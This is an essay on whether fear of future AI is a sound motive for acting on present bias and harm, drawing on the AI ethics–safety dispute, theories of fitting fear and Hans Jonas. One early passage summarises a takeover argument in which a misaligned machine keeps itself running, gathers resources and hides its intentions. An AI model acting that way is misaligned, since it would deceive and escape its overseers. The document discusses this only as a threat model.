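# Is fear of future AI a sound motive for acting on bias and safety today?

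## What is the dispute about, and what makes a motive sound?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help doctors reach diagnoses, lenders decide on loans and employers choose whom to hire. For more than a decade, researchers have recorded harm from such systems, much of it to already disadvantaged groups. Over the same period, some scientists and executives have also warned that far more capable future systems might escape human control and even cause human extinction. Some people now work on AI because they fear those future systems. Critics answer that people hurt by today's systems should come first.

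The dispute is partly about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and partly about money and attention. It is also about whether fear of what AI may become is a sound motive for acting on the AI that exists now.

### The terms

Algorithmic bias is systematic disadvantage that an automated system imposes on a group of people without justification. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) describes a well-known case, an Amazon recruiting tool that was trained on mostly male résumés and came to prefer male candidates. Amazon no longer uses it. A tool that ranks licensed electricians above unlicensed ones also puts a group at a disadvantage, but it isn't biased under this definition because the disadvantage is justified. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) uses "bias" more loosely, for any pattern that disproportionately favours or disfavours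 particular people or groups.

Present harm is damage or wrong that people can already trace to AI systems in use. In 2023, facial-recognition software wrongly matched Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, to a suspect. Police arrested her and held her for 11 hours. Not all present harm involves bias. Rolling Stone India also describes content moderators in Kenya, some paid as little as $1.32 an hour, who reported trauma from watching videos of murder and child abuse to help train ChatGPT to recognize explicit material.

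Two overlapping research communities have formed around these worries. AI ethics deals mainly with present harms. For example, the 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, warned that large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, absorb the slant of the websites they learn from, such as Wikipedia, where women and girls then made up less than 15 percent of contributors. AI safety deals mainly with loss of control and catastrophe from more capable systems. Crawford and Calo (2016) mention an early example, Google's proposal for a "red button" that researchers could press if a system seemed to be getting out of control.

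In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) says the two fields differ mostly in emphasis. Häggström, a mathematician, says his own contributions are mostly on the safety side. He opens with Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who thought the two names meant nearly the same thing until he started working on safety at OpenAI in 2022 and learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks this quip exaggerates, though less than he would like.

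Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The second part follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe even if people survive in it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe that most of the debate on AI is about extinction alone, and they prefer to reserve the term for that. According to Bristow and colleagues' glossary, the term in AI ethics also covers threats to the existence of particular people or communities. Both usages appear in public debate. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which current AI rests, said that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than machines taking over. Rolling Stone India retorted that worsening racism and sexism is an existential concern too.

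The usual example of an existential risk from AI is a takeover, and Häggström sets out the argument for it step by step:

- It is possible to build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever taking over the world requires.
- Developers could do this in the not-too-distant future.
- Unless they take great care to align the machine's goals with human values, it may pursue very different goals and rank them above human welfare.

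He adds that almost any goal would give such a machine reason to keep itself running, gather resources and hide its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them. He argues that the possibility has enough support that ignoring it would be foolish, though he does not claim to have proved it.

A takeover of this kind is a speculative risk, meaning that people infer it from argument or projection, with no recorded case of the harm. A speculative risk is not necessarily improbable. An observed risk is one supported by recorded cases or measurements of the harm. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica examined software that judges use to assess the risk of reoffending, and found that it mistakenly flagged black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. One can use figures like these to estimate the next defendant's chance of being wrongly flagged.

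### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Much of the literature sorts the two sets of concerns by date, with bias as the near-term problem and loss of control as the long-term one. Häggström wants to drop these labels because forecasts have shortened. The most respected analysis of 2020, by Ajeya Cotra, put the median date for transformative AI three decades away. By June 2024, when he was writing, estimates were often under ten years, and he noted that they were shorter still closer to Silicon Valley. Calling something "long-term" when many leading experts expect it within the decade invites confusion. People who doubt those forecasts can still accept the point, since using the label means assuming one side of an unresolved disagreement is right.

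Bristow and colleagues find the label "near-term" just as inaccurate, because bias, inequality and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future. It can also suggest that people who put discrimination first are short-sighted, while "long-term" lets the other side congratulate itself on its foresight. They have doubts about "ethics" and "safety" as well, since protecting people in the distant future is itself an ethical question, and a man arrested on a false match could fairly say that his safety was at stake. But those two names at least refer to communities that exist. The time labels conflate when a harm occurs with how well anyone can document it. A documented harm, such as discrimination by a hiring tool, may still be happening in 2050, while a speculative catastrophe might arrive next year or never.

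### From 2016 to 2023

The distraction argument is the complaint that fear of future AI crowds out present problems. It predates ChatGPT. In October 2016, Crawford and Calo wrote in *Nature* that fears about future impacts were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. They pointed out that hospitals and courtrooms had begun to rely on such systems, but there was no agreed method for assessing their sustained effects on people.

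Crawford and Calo cited a 2013 study which found that Google searches for first names common among black people were 25 percent more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-records checks. They also cited Chicago, where police used algorithm-generated "heat maps" to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that the maps made certain people more likely to be targets of police attention and did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo thought that thought experiments about superintelligent machines were too narrow a guide, though they did not call them worthless. They asked funders to pay for studies of how AI systems affect everyone they touch, from conception to regulation.

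The argument became public in the spring of 2023. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March that gathered more than 30,000 signatures, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked about propaganda and lost jobs as well as nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The first work cited in the letter's notes is the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), replied on 31 March. It agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. It blamed AI's harms on the people and corporations that deploy automated systems.

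In May, after leaving Google, Hinton spoke publicly about the dangers of AI. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, told Fortune (2023) that it was "a privilege" for him to skip past discrimination that was already hurting people. She was upset that he had not spoken out while he had power at the company, especially after Gebru's departure in 2020, which Gebru calls a firing and Google calls a resignation. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to today's problems. They were stating the harm-focused approach, the view that action on AI should first address present harms and the people who suffer them.

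The second open letter, published on 30 May, was a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the harm that people around the world already feel from AI, but the signed statement did not include this.

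*Nature* returned to the subject in June with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, reprinted the paragraphs that give the editorial's two objections. The editors argued that talk of an all-powerful machine feeds competition between nations, which helps technology firms attract investment and fend off regulation. They also argued that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) replied that the critics were making the absurd assumption that nobody can worry about two things at once. Both men have led Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they had a stake in the dispute.

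That August, Hinton told a reporter that the possibility that digital intelligence would become much smarter than humans and "replace us as the apex intelligence" was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. In the same sentence, he said that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent action. Häggström accuses Gebru and her co-author Émile Torres of later quoting the sentence without its last 14 words, which were about this urgency.

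With those words restored, the two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Hinton thinks bias needs urgent work, and the DAIR reply agreed with part of the pause letter. Bristow and colleagues describe two remaining disagreements, one about probability and one about values. People in AI safety tend to think that uncontrollable systems will eventually be possible, while people in AI ethics tend to think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Safety work leans towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics work gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. These are tendencies, and many people fit neither description.

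### Four tests of a motive

Both DAIR's reply and the *Nature* editorual used the word "fearmongering". The word covers several complaints that are better considered separately, because one might be right about fear of future AI while another is wrong. A motive is any feeling or reason that moves a person to act, and one can ask at least four questions about it.

One question is whether the danger warrants the fear. Philosophers call fear fitting when its object is dangerous, so a hiker's fear of a viper is fitting, but terror of a harmless grass snake is not. When Mittelstadt and Wachter speak of science fiction, they are in effect saying that fear of future AI is not fitting.

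One way to judge a motive is to ask whether acting from it does the agent credit. Suppose two drivers slow down outside a school, one for the sake of the children and the other because of a speed camera. The children are equally safe, but most people would think better of the first driver. This credit, which depends on the agent's reason for acting, is usually called moral worth. Mitchell's remark about privilege concerns moral worth, since it was a complaint about Hinton himself rather than his forecast.

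One test of a motive is whether it leads to good decisions. Fear can be fitting and still do harm, as when a swimmer caught in a current panics and swims straight against it. The *Nature* editors worry about this kind of harm in an arms race. If fear of powerful AI drives governments to build it first, the fear makes matters worse, however accurate it was.

In 2016, Crawford and Calo pressed the question of whether fear of future AI directs effort to the right problems. A laboratory could reason well from a justified fear and still work on the less important problem.

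None of these tests settles whether the act was right. People often do the right thing for poor reasons. Crawford and Calo describe companies that take basic steps on AI to avoid scrutiny from government or the press. One of their examples is Google's change to its image-recognition software in 2015, after the software had labelled a black couple as gorillas. The change was right whatever Google's motive. Good reasons can also lead to bad acts. When developers filtered abusive language out of the text that trains language models, some filters also removed words such as "twink", a slur that gay people had reclaimed. Even if the developers wanted only to protect minorities from abuse, they removed some of the ways those minorities talk about themselves.

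### Two firms and one hiring tool

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, take the same action and differ only in their motives. Both use the same program to rank applicants for engineering jobs. The vendor trained it on ten years of hiring records in which most of the successful candidates were men, and it scores women below men with the same qualifications. Each firm discovers the fault in a routine check, withdraws the program, retrains it, confirms that equally qualified men and women now receive equal scores, and starts using it again. The two repairs cost the same and work equally well.

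Alder's directors order the repair because they fear where AI is heading. A fairly simple program picked up a preference that nobody had chosen, and nobody noticed for years. They dread what a far stronger system would do with such a flaw. Birch's directors have no particular view about future AI. They order the repair because the program is turning away women who deserve an interview, and they think this wrongs those women. Each board has only this one reason, though a real board's motives would be more mixed.

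Next year's applicants could not tell the two firms apart, but the women whom the program rejected last year might be able to. Unlike Alder's reason taken alone, Birch's reason for fixing the program is also a reason to write to those women and look at their applications again.

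## When is fear the right response to an uncertain danger?

Suppose a critic tells Alder's directors that they should be ashamed of worrying about imaginary machines while their own program is turning away women. The critic may be right that they should be ashamed, but it doesn't follow that future machines are harmless.

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson called this kind of inference the moralistic fallacy. In a 2000 paper that Yao calls "now-canonical", they separated two things people mean when they call an emotion appropriate. They may mean that it fits, or presents its object accurately, as fear of a viper does, or that it is morally right to feel it. Mason's *Dimensions of Emotional Fit* uses their example of a recently widowed parent, who may do wrong to feel all the grief that the death merits because so much grief could harm the children further, even though it would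 fit the loss.

Whether fear is useful is also separate from whether it fits the danger. In *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, Fritz imagines an eccentric billionaire who will pay you a thousand dollars if you feel no amusement at a very funny joke. You would benefit from not being amused, but the joke would still be funny. Similarly, fear of AI might attract money for safety research even if AI were harmless. Hans Jonas's argument for a duty to fear concerns propriety rather than fit.

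### What fear is about

Blatter (2025), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, gives a standard account in which fear is about a probability, above zero and below one, of harm to something a person values. You can feel reassured if a wild boar can't possibly reach you, and sadness or pain fits better than fear if it has already hurt you.

It is hard to decide whose estimate of the probability of harm should determine whether fear is right. In Blatter's main example, your broker calls to say that the stock market has crashed, and your phone dies before she can say more. You panic about your savings. The money is already lost or already safe, so in one sense the outcome is no longer a matter of chance, but your fear is clearly reasonable. Blatter concludes that we should judge fear first by the person's evidence. Fear is warranted if the evidence justifies taking the possibility of harm seriously,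 and fitting if it would still be warranted with better information. He leaves open how much better, but there has to be a limit. If the standard were knowledge of the whole future, no fear would ever be fitting, because every outcome would be certain.

Nobody yet knows how dangerous future AI will be. Suppose people learn in 2060 that no machine could ever have escaped human control. Someone who feared such an escape in 2026 would have feared a danger that didn't exist, though perhaps with good reason at the time. Fritz uses "fitting" for this standard, which judges fear by the evidence available to the person, and Blatter calls it warrant. It is the only standard anyone can apply to fear of future AI today.

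Fear itself may sometimes be evidence of danger. In *Reasons for Fear*, Díaz and Tappolet argue that fear can make people aware of danger, and they oppose the "reactive" theory that you must already see a tiger as dangerous before you can be afraid of it. But they accept that fear sometimes depends on a prior belief about danger, and fear of an AI takeover usually does. People come to it through an argument such as Häggström's or through a forecast, so a reader who is terrified by the argument has no more evidence than one who reads it calmly.

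Much of this fear might be better described as anxiety. According to Mason, the goal of fear is to become safe from its object. Fritz describes anxiety as a response to a bad outcome that the person's evidence leaves open, and says it disposes people to gather information, deliberate and take more care over risks. A hiker who meets a bear is afraid and backs away, while one who finds a fresh paw print is anxious and looks around. Future AI is more like the paw print, since nobody can back away from a system that doesn't exist yet. If Blatter is right that any real probability of harm is enough for fear, the line between the two emotions is thin, and Fritz's argument about anxiety also applies to fear.

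### The Terrible Lottery

Fritz starts from what he calls the Simple View, on which anxiety about an outcome is fitting whenever the outcome would be bad and the person's evidence doesn't settle whether it will happen.

Fritz uses a case called Terrible Lottery to test how unlikely a harm can be before anxiety stops being fitting. Someone has entered you, against your will, in a lottery that draws one of 1,000 slips of paper. Only one slip has your name on it. If the organizers draw it, you must give away your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Some anxiety is surely fitting. Fritz thinks some anxiety still fits with 100,000 slips, and he invites anyone who disagrees to imagine a worse penalty.

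"Doesn't settle" could mean only that the probability is between zero and one, or, more strictly, that the evidence makes it rational to suspend judgement. Fritz thinks he can rationally believe that Bigfoot will not murder him tonight, so the stricter reading rules out that worry, but not worry about a car accident or identity theft. The difference matters for AI because people who dismiss a takeover as science fiction treat it like the Bigfoot murder, while their opponents treat it like the car accident. Which comparison is right depends on the evidence for a takeover, so it can't be decided from the Simple View alone.

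Fritz also makes the more surprising claim that if an emotion is fitting, a person who doesn't feel it is falling short. Suppose you learn of a significant chance of massive ecological disaster and feel only the twinge you feel when your niece is about to stub her toe. Your anxiety is about the right thing but far too weak. He argues that feeling nothing can't be any better.

The demand to feel anxiety is less secure than the claim that small chances of harm can make anxiety fitting. If a fitting emotion is an accurate one, then feeling nothing might not be a mistake, just as a thermometer that is switched off isn't wrong about the temperature. Fritz would answer that the unmoved person still seems to be making a mistake. Perhaps, but we may only suspect that person of not caring, which is a moral complaint rather than one about accuracy.

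The last step concerns prudence. Anxiety is unpleasant, so a person has some reason to avoid it unless it does some good. Worrying that you left the stove on makes you go back and check, and worrying about a stock market crash may lead you to spread your investments, even though you can't stop the crash. Fritz thinks such cases are the exception. In another of his examples, a surgeon has just finished operating on someone you love. The operation is equally likely to have succeeded or to have done irreparable harm, and you will learn which in five minutes. Your anxiety is fitting, but it can't help anyone.

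Fritz rejects two other reasons for thinking that fitting anxiety is good for you, that it keeps you in touch with the truth and that a good person would feel it. Someone who has just read about historical atrocities can put the book out of mind without losing any true beliefs about them. And if a drug removed your anxiety while you waited for news of a loved one's operation, you would love them no less. Fritz concludes that, for almost everyone, far more anxiety is fitting than is prudent.

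### Can the conclusion be avoided?

Fritz considers four ways to limit how much anxiety fittingness requires. One is that it requires anxiety only about dangers a person is attending to. He finds this odd, since a self-centred person could then avoid any requirement to feel distress at racial injustice by never thinking about it. Even if the proposal is right, anyone who listens to the evening news attends to plenty of terrible possibilities, so it would still require a lot of anxiety.

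Another proposal is to set a threshold, so that only a sufficiently bad and likely outcome requires anxiety. Fritz objects with the example of a child playing with a dangerous toy behind an unbreakable transparent barrier. There is a 5 percent chance that the toy will slip and blind the child in one eye. Someone who watched closely and felt nothing would seem to be reacting wrongly, so the threshold must be low, and the news reports many harms that are worse and more likely. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the child is in plain view and has the watcher's full attention, which is true of few items on the news. Combining the two proposals would considerably reduce how much anxiety is required, but some conflict with prudence would remain, because the watcher's anxiety is useless too.

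Anxiety may become less fitting with time, as some philosophers think grief does. Fritz replies that if you hear about the operation at 8 in the morning and will learn the result just after midnight, it is fitting to be more anxious at midnight than at noon. But in his example, the news is due at a set time. The danger from future AI has no set date, so the idea that anxiety becomes less fitting may apply better to it than to surgery.

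The most drastic proposal is that anxiety is fitting only when it can help a person decide what to do. The surgery and billionaire cases both count against this. An asteroid heading for Earth is dangerous whether or not anyone can deflect it.

### How afraid, and moved to do what?

If a 1 in 100,000 chance of three months in solitary confinement is enough for fitting anxiety, then a 1 in 100,000 chance of human extinction is too. Many critics of AI safety could grant this without changing their minds about anything else, since they can call a risk negligible without calling it zero. Fear of present harm passes the same test, since a woman who applies for a job through a tool like Alder's has a much higher chance of being marked down by it. Knowing that both fears are fitting isn't enough for a funder to choose which problem to work on, or for a worried person to know how worried to be.

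Mason holds that an emotion is fitting only if its strength matches its object, so it is a mistake to feel only slightly ashamed of something very shameful. The strength of fear should depend on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 10 should be much more afraid than someone who puts it at 1 in 100,000, and neither can show that the other's fear is out of proportion without first establishing how likely extinction is.

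Fear cannot be exactly proportional to danger. Expected-value reasoning multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, so one danger can come out 10,000 times worse than another, but nobody can be 10,000 times as frightened of it. People can still recognize a gross mismatch, such as panic over a stubbed toe, without knowing exactly how much fear other dangers warrant.

D'Arms and Jacobson later proposed a stricter standard for fear. In a 2023 book that Mason quotes, they count something as dangerous only if it is likely enough and bad enough to merit "one's complete and immediate attention on avoiding the threat". A ticket in the 100,000-slip lottery would hardly meet this standard, even if some anxiety about it is fitting. A tiny probability would also no longer be enough to make fear of future AI fitting. People who defend that fear would have to show that the danger deserves full attention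 now, which harm-focused critics deny.

Mason's own proposal, the hybrid account, adds a requirement about motivation. Fear not only represents something as dangerous but also holds the attention, prepares the body for action and interrupts whatever a person was doing. Mason imagines Tony, whose fear correctly represents something as mildly dangerous, but who can think only of getting away from it. His fear as a whole is therefore out of proportion. On the hybrid account, fear is fitting only if it represents the danger accurately and the balance of relevant reasons supports the motivation that comes with it. The relevant reasons are those that bear on how fearsome the object is, so a billionaire's bribe doesn't count.

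A person can make a reasonable forecast of a danger and still be too strongly or too weakly motivated by it. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 1 in 1,000, but can't read a paper on biased hiring without thinking about takeover again, is too strongly motivated for that estimate. A laboratory director who sincerely puts the chance at 1 in 10, but feels almost no pull to make the laboratory's systems safer, is too weakly motivated.

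A fitting motivation doesn't settle what to do. A person who fears a snake can step back from it, but two people who equally want to be safe from future AI may disagree about whether to halt its development or to build a safer system before somebody builds a worse one. Their wish for safety can be fitting on the hybrid account, but they still need evidence about which plan would work.

Some philosophers would reject this approach. In *Affective Engagement*, Pål-Wallin denies that an emotion is fitting because it represents its object accurately, and argues that fittingness depends on what the particular person cares about and is committed to. On that view, two people with the same evidence might fittingly fear different things because they care about different things. Asking whose fear was fitting would then help a funder even less in choosing between their projects.

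### Does the usual fear have the wrong object?

Johnson and Verdicchio, in *AI Anxiety* (2017), agree that people have good reason to be anxious about AI, but they think most of the anxiety has the wrong target. They trace this to three errors.

They call the first sociotechnical blindness. A program is only lines of code until people install it, maintain it and treat its output as meaningful. They say that imagining AI running the world without people is like imagining a stock exchange where trading bots keep trading after nobody wants to make money and no companies stand behind the shares.

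The second error is to confuse a machine's autonomy with the human capacity to choose. Engineers may call a robot vacuum cleaner autonomous only because it moves in response to its sensors. Johnson and Verdicchio criticize a scenario by Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, in which a chess-playing robot kills to avoid being unplugged, by asking who gave the robot a knife.

The third error is to consider only the end of a long development process and ignore the many human decisions that lead to it. The paper concludes that people should be anxious about those who invest in AI, design it and decide when it has been tested enough.

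Lemay, Basnet and Doleck (2020) found in *Fearing the Robot Apocalypse* that AI anxiety reflects the real effects of automation as well as popular talk of killer robots, so confusion doesn't explain all of it. But the cause of a fear doesn't determine whether the fear fits the danger, since someone can learn of a real danger from a bad film.

A better reply is that we can fear both the people and the machine. Blatter points out that "I fear the boar" and "I fear being harmed by the boar" may describe the same situation. We can fear both a source of danger and the harm it might cause, and a chain of causes may contain several sources. If a neighbour lets an aggressive dog run loose, the neighbour is to blame, but it still makes sense to fear the dog.

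Johnson and Verdicchio make concessions that support this reply. They accept that poorly bounded AI can escape human control, and that switching it off will become harder as people come to depend on it. People could therefore go on maintaining a system they no longer control. The danger doesn't require human-like autonomy either, just as a chess program can beat you without wanting to win. Human decisions do keep any particular future from being inevitable, but on Blatter's definition fear requires an uncertain harm, not an inevitable one.

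Their objection is stronger against what people do with the fear than against the fear itself. People who want to be safe have to act on something they can change, and for now that includes the decisions of investors, designers and managers. A regulator who thinks only about what the software can do will not ask who decided that the tests were good enough, or who stood to gain from an early release.

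## Is it morally good to act from fear?

Alder's directors could be right about how dangerous future AI is and still deserve less credit than Birch's directors for the same repair. Philosophers disagree about which motives earn moral credit, but Birch's directors would deserve more of it on most of the well-known accounts.

### Moral worth and the two firms

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer, even a child, the same price because honesty is good for business. The prices are fair, but Kant gives the shopkeeper no moral credit for them. More controversially, he also denies moral worth to the acts of a kind man who helps people because he enjoys making them happy. Kant thinks the man deserves praise and encouragement. But in his view, an act has moral worth only if the person does it because it is a duty.

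Birch's directors pass this test if they repair the program because they owe applicants fair treatment. If they merely feel sorry for the women, Kant would class them with the kind man. Alder's directors fail because they act only from dread. They could have passed, even while afraid, if they had repaired the program because they believed they had a duty to help prevent a catastrophe.

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill says that saving a drowning person is right whether the rescuer acts out of duty or in the hope of a reward. The motive affects only how we should judge the rescuer. A critic asked about a tyrant who pulls an enemy out of the sea to torture him. Mill replied that the tyrant has a different intention and is therefore doing a different act, since the rescue is only the first step in the torture. Alder and Birch both intend to make the program score equally qualified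 people equally, so on Mill's view both repairs are right. Mill thought a motive mattered especially as a sign of lasting character, so he would want to know what else Alder's directors tend to do when they are frightened.

Two more recent accounts tie credit to the reasons that make an act right. Julia Markovits argues in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010) that an act has moral worth when the agent's reasons for doing it are the reasons that justify it. Nomy Arpaly defends a similar view in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), using the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he is doing wrong. Kant couldn't credit Huck with acting from duty, but Arpaly gives him credit because he responds to Jim as a person, even if he couldn't explain this himself.

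The repair is right mainly because the program denies qualified women a fair chance. Birch's directors act for that reason, without needing a theory of discrimination, while Alder's directors act for another reason.

### What if the fear passed?

Suppose that in March a researcher convinces Alder's directors, correctly, that no machine will ever escape human control. In April they discover that their promotion software also marks women down. They no longer have the motive that led them to fix the hiring program, while Birch's directors would still have theirs. This seems a serious objection to acting from fear.

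Alder's defenders can reply that every motive depends on some belief. If someone persuaded Birch's directors that women make worse engineers, they would think the lower scores were justified and leave the program alone.

The reply is correct, but Birch's directors would lose their motive only if they came to believe something false. Alder's directors can lose theirs by learning the truth about future machines and reasoning faultlessly, even while the software still treats women unfairly. Their motive depends on a fact unrelated to what the firm owes those women. Kant's shopkeeper is in the same position, because he would have no reason to charge fair prices if cheating became more profitable.

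The objection is weaker against the repair that Alder has already made. A lifeguard who saves a swimmer today out of concern for him deserves full credit, even if she will tire of her job next summer. What people would do in other circumstances is evidence about their character, which is what interested Mill. On Markovits's account, Alder's directors lack credit because of the reason they acted on, and they would lack it even if their fear never faded. Birch's motive might not last either, since directors can lose interest in fairness.

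### Fear for oneself and fear for others

Alder's directors may not all be afraid for the same people. Suppose the finance director is afraid that a runaway system will kill him. The chair is 80 and expects to die before anyone builds such a system, but she is afraid for her grandchildren and for people she will never meet.

The finance director resembles Kant's shopkeeper. He isn't wrong to want to stay alive, but the women the program rejected would have no reason to thank him. The chair, like Birch's directors, is moved by harm to other people, though not the people the program has harmed.

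Markovits's account is harder to apply to the chair, because an act can be right for several reasons. If repairing a hiring program makes a later catastrophe even slightly less likely, the safety of future people is one of the reasons the repair is right, and the chair deserves some credit for acting on it. If the repair makes no such difference, her concern is still admirable, but it benefits people only by luck. In both cases she has overlooked the most obvious reason to fix the program.

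Fear of extinction often mixes fear for oneself with fear for others, since extinction would kill the frightened person along with everyone else. One way to separate the two is to ask whether the person would worry as much if the catastrophe were certain to come after their own death. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought most people's fear would fade in that case, and that they had a duty to counteract this.

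### Jonas on people who don't exist yet

Jonas was a German Jew who studied under Martin Heidegger and left Germany after the Nazis took power. Coronel Tarancón (2023) recounts in *La sabiduría del temor* that Jonas vowed to return only as a soldier in a victorious army. He joined the British army, and when he reached his home town he learned that the Nazis had murdered his mother at Auschwitz. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, influenced the German Greens. It is about environmental ruin and biotechnology rather than AI.

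Jonas argued that technology had made older ethics inadequate. Earlier moral philosophers dealt mostly with people who lived near each other and with consequences that came soon. Neither Aristotle nor Kant had to consider that humans might become able to end human life. Kant held that if you ought to do something, you can do it. As Coronel Tarancón explains, Jonas reversed this by saying that people have duties to the future because they now have power over it.

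Jonas separated the question of why people have an obligation from the question of how it comes to move them. Even a perfect proof of an obligation would change nothing if nobody could feel its force. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, notes that Jonas expected this feeling to come from encounters with particular people and things, not from Kantian reverence for the moral law. But nobody can encounter a person who will be born in 2150. You will be afraid without trying if a flood threatens your street, but you may feel nothing about one that will drown strangers in two centuries. Ferguson finds some support for this in the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's argument that moral judgements move us less when their objects aren't in front of us.

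Jonas concluded that we have a duty to imagine, with the help of the best available science, what our actions may do to future people, and a further duty to let that thought affect us. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, quotes his contrast between this fear and the fear of violent death described by Thomas Hobbes, which overcomes people when they see the danger. Jonas called the fear of violent death "pathological" in Kant's sense, meaning that it happens to us, not that it is a sickness. Fear for future people has to be "a spiritual sort of fear", which we cultivate deliberately. Jonas thought that ordinary fear would mostly be enough to prevent nuclear war. He worried more about slow damage from consumption, pollution and population growth, because it frightens hardly anyone.

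Jonas preferred fear to hope because he thought that people recognize evils more easily than goods and disagree about them less. This is the basis of his heuristics of fear, the method of imagining what we could lose to learn what we must protect. One of his examples was Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. If its drugged and contented citizens appall us, we discover that we value more than contentment. The story can show us this even if it is an unlikely forecast. As Dinneen explains, Jonas thought that an uncertain prediction could lead us to a moral principle that was not itself uncertain.

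Jonas also made the stronger claim that we should act on the worse forecast when experts disagree about where a technology will lead and humanity's future is at stake. He reasoned that the stakes are large and that our power to change the world exceeds our ability to predict the results. The rule rests on an axiom that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. Coronel Tarancón presents this as an argument about a bet. Whatever we gain from a technology is finite, but the loss of humanity would be infinite, because nobody would be left to win anything back.

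The method of imagining losses needs much less support than the priority rule. Imagining an unlikely catastrophe takes only an afternoon, so the bare possibility is reason enough to do it. Following the priority rule, however, could mean giving up a useful technology, and people might die as a result. The rule therefore needs some account of how likely the bad outcome has to be, which is the problem that precautionary principles address.

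Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) explains in *The Heuristics of Fear* that Jonas based our obligations on the value of life and of beings who can take responsibility for it, and that it is a common misunderstanding to think he based them on fear. For Jonas, fear was only a first motive for meeting those obligations, a "first word" and not the last. Imagine a woman who smells smoke, goes to look, and calls the fire brigade because there are people in the house next door. Her alarm made her look, but she made the call for her neighbours' sake. Someone who follows Jonas's advice successfully is in a similar position, and has a much better claim to moral credit than Alder's finance director.

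### Can you have a duty to feel afraid?

Ferguson thinks that when Jonas said people ought to feel fear, he was demanding the emotion itself, not just calling it fitting, useful or virtuous. The same goes for the climate activist Greta Thunberg, who told an audience at Davos in 2019 that she wanted them to panic. The obvious objection is that people can't become frightened on command, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

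Ferguson answers with Aristotle's definition of fear as a pain or disturbance that comes from imagining a future evil. We have some choice about what we imagine, though not about what we perceive. A driver who once nearly crashed at a junction can deliberately remember the near miss when she next approaches the junction, and take more care. Aristotle also thought fear makes distant dangers seem close and people more inclined to deliberate. In the *Politics*, he advises those who want to preserve a constitution to make faraway dangers seem near, so that citizens stay alert like sentries at night. On Ferguson's reading, Jonas gives this task to every citizen, whose duty is to use their imagination to reflect in a way that may change what they feel.

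This interpretation might have surprised Jonas. After the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer wrote to praise the book's Aristotelian spirit, Jonas remarked that Aristotle had played little role in his thinking. Ferguson finds the remark puzzling because the book ends with an allusion to Aristotle's ethics. The interpretation can be useful even if Aristotle had no influence on Jonas, but it weakens the demand. Someone who studies the forecasts, pictures the victims carefully and remains calm may have done everything the duty requires, which is less than Thunberg was asking for.

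Ferguson adds that people who make these demands are often asking someone to share a group's feelings. If a friend at work says that everyone is angry about conditions there and you should be too, you have a reason, though not a strong one, to ask yourself why you aren't. The group may be wrong, and a foolish fear can spread through it as easily as a sensible one.

Ferguson argues that such a duty makes sense, but he has several objections to Jonas's own argument. One is that people can recognize duties to future generations through reasoning alone. An engineer can design a bridge to last a century without picturing anyone falling off it. Jonas might say that most of us are too indifferent for reasoning to be enough, but Ferguson points out that this is a psychological claim made without empirical evidence.

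Jonas also didn't say who should be afraid, or how much. As he states it, the duty seems to apply equally to a child and a head of government, and it could be unusually hard on some neurodivergent people. Ferguson suggests the duty might depend on a person's power, how much they contribute to the damage and how much they can bear emotionally. If the same applied to AI, the head of a laboratory would have a much greater duty to imagine a catastrophe than someone looking for a job.

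Fear can also lead to paralysis, despair or denial. Jonas wanted it to give way to what he called the courage of responsibility, but Ferguson complains that Jonas offered little guidance on how to move from one to the other.

### Does Jonas's fear license authoritarian rule?

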